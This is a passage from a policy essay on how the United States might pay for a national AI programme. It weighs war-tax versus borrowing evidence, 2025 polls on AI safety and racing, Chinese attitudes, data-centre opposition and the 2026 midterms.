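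Research on domestic programmes supports the same conclusion. PsyPost's *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay* describes a study in which most people supported public pre-kindergarten, but support fell by nearly 30 points when the programme came with higher taxes at every income level. This suggests that a payroll tax to fund an AI programme would be much riskier politically than a tax limited to the rich. The income surtax considered earlier lies somewhere in between. None of these experiments was about AI, though, and wealthy people who dislike a tax have more ways to fight it than survey respondents do.

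Given these results, a government can fund the programme through a visible tax and risk losing voters' support, or it can borrow and keep their support but give them little reason to check what the programme is doing. Kreps calls this lack of scrutiny an "accountability gap". The classic example is President Johnson's delay in asking for a tax to fund the Vietnam War. Kreps thinks the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would have lost support much sooner if Americans had paid for them through a war tax.

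This seems hard to reconcile with the 87 percent who called their taxes fair during the Second World War. According to Tankel's summary in *How Are America's Wars Financed?*, Kreps argues that people accept sacrifices for wars of survival but not for limited ones. Since 1945 the United States has fought only limited wars, and Americans already pay higher peacetime taxes than their grandparents did. Supporters of an AI programme would have to convince people that it belonged with the wars of survival. They believe that it does, but it is harder to persuade people to make sacrifices over a threat that might arrive in a few years than over an attack that has already happened. In October 1941, 82 percent of Americans still opposed sending part of the army to Europe to help Britain.

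Voters still have power when costs are hidden. Anthony Dworkin, in the same group of reviews, notes that the Iraq War helped Barack Obama win the presidency in 2008, even though no war tax had drawn attention to its cost. Dworkin also points out that presidents often continue wars because they fear being blamed for stopping, a fear that a tax would not necessarily remove. The same fear could keep an AI programme going after it had become unlikely to succeed. Loan guarantees and priority orders would be even less visible to voters than ordinary debt, so Congress would need some other way to show them the cost, such as publishing an annual estimate.

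### What Americans think about AI

Americans want their country to be good at AI, but few want to rush. In spring 2025, a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that favours American leadership in technology, found that about four in five adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In addition, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while only 9 percent preferred to go as fast as possible with fewer rules.

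Many people want to win the AI race and also want to keep the safety rules, and these wishes don't have to conflict. But a national programme "dedicated to racing", as the US-China commission proposed, would appeal to the first wish at the expense of the second.

Other surveys from 2025 found similar caution. Half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in June that AI's growing use made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October, 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, and few people would endorse an AI that nobody could control, so the poll is better evidence of worry than of support for any particular law.

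None of these questions stated what the goal would cost. If a special tax had the same effect as in the war experiments, support for a national AI programme would fall by around 10 points, but the effect could easily be larger, since people who doubt the goal already have a reason to refuse. Opinion on public ownership would be just as sensitive to wording. Public ownership could mean Senator Sanders's promise of $1,000 a year for every American or the purchase of a developer for $1.3 trillion, and pollsters would surely get different answers depending on which they described.

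In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The true gap is probably smaller, because online panels in China overrepresent educated city dwellers, and some people may avoid criticizing a technology that their government promotes. The question also didn't measure willingness to pay higher taxes for AI.

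*Paying the Defense Bill* (Cappella Zielinski and Gerstle, 2023) offers a reason why China might find it easier to raise the money as well. A rising power can present taxes as an investment in a better future, whereas a dominant one has to ask people to pay to keep what they already have. On this argument, American leaders will tend to borrow. But China's leaders have promised their citizens rising living standards, and slower growth makes that promise harder to keep while funding a large military or AI budget. The British results from the war experiments also suggest that reluctance to pay is not unique to Americans.

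### Data centres and the 2026 midterms

Even a programme with national approval needs communities that will let it build. In a September 2025 poll by the energy news site Heatmap, 44 percent of Americans said they would support a data centre near their home and 42 percent said they would oppose one. That was before the 2026 election campaign, in which candidates blamed data centres for high electricity bills. The evidence for that claim is mixed, but households notice when their own bills go up, whatever the cause.

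Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and analysts disagree about how much AI had to do with it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

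Both could be right, since candidates can talk a great deal about something that few people vote on. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, so AI isn't needed to explain the result. Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly while groups that favour safety rules did well. That is suggestive, but campaign groups often back candidates who were likely to win anyway. The local ballot measures are better evidence of willingness to bear the burdens of AI, because people voted on a specific project and would have to live with the result.
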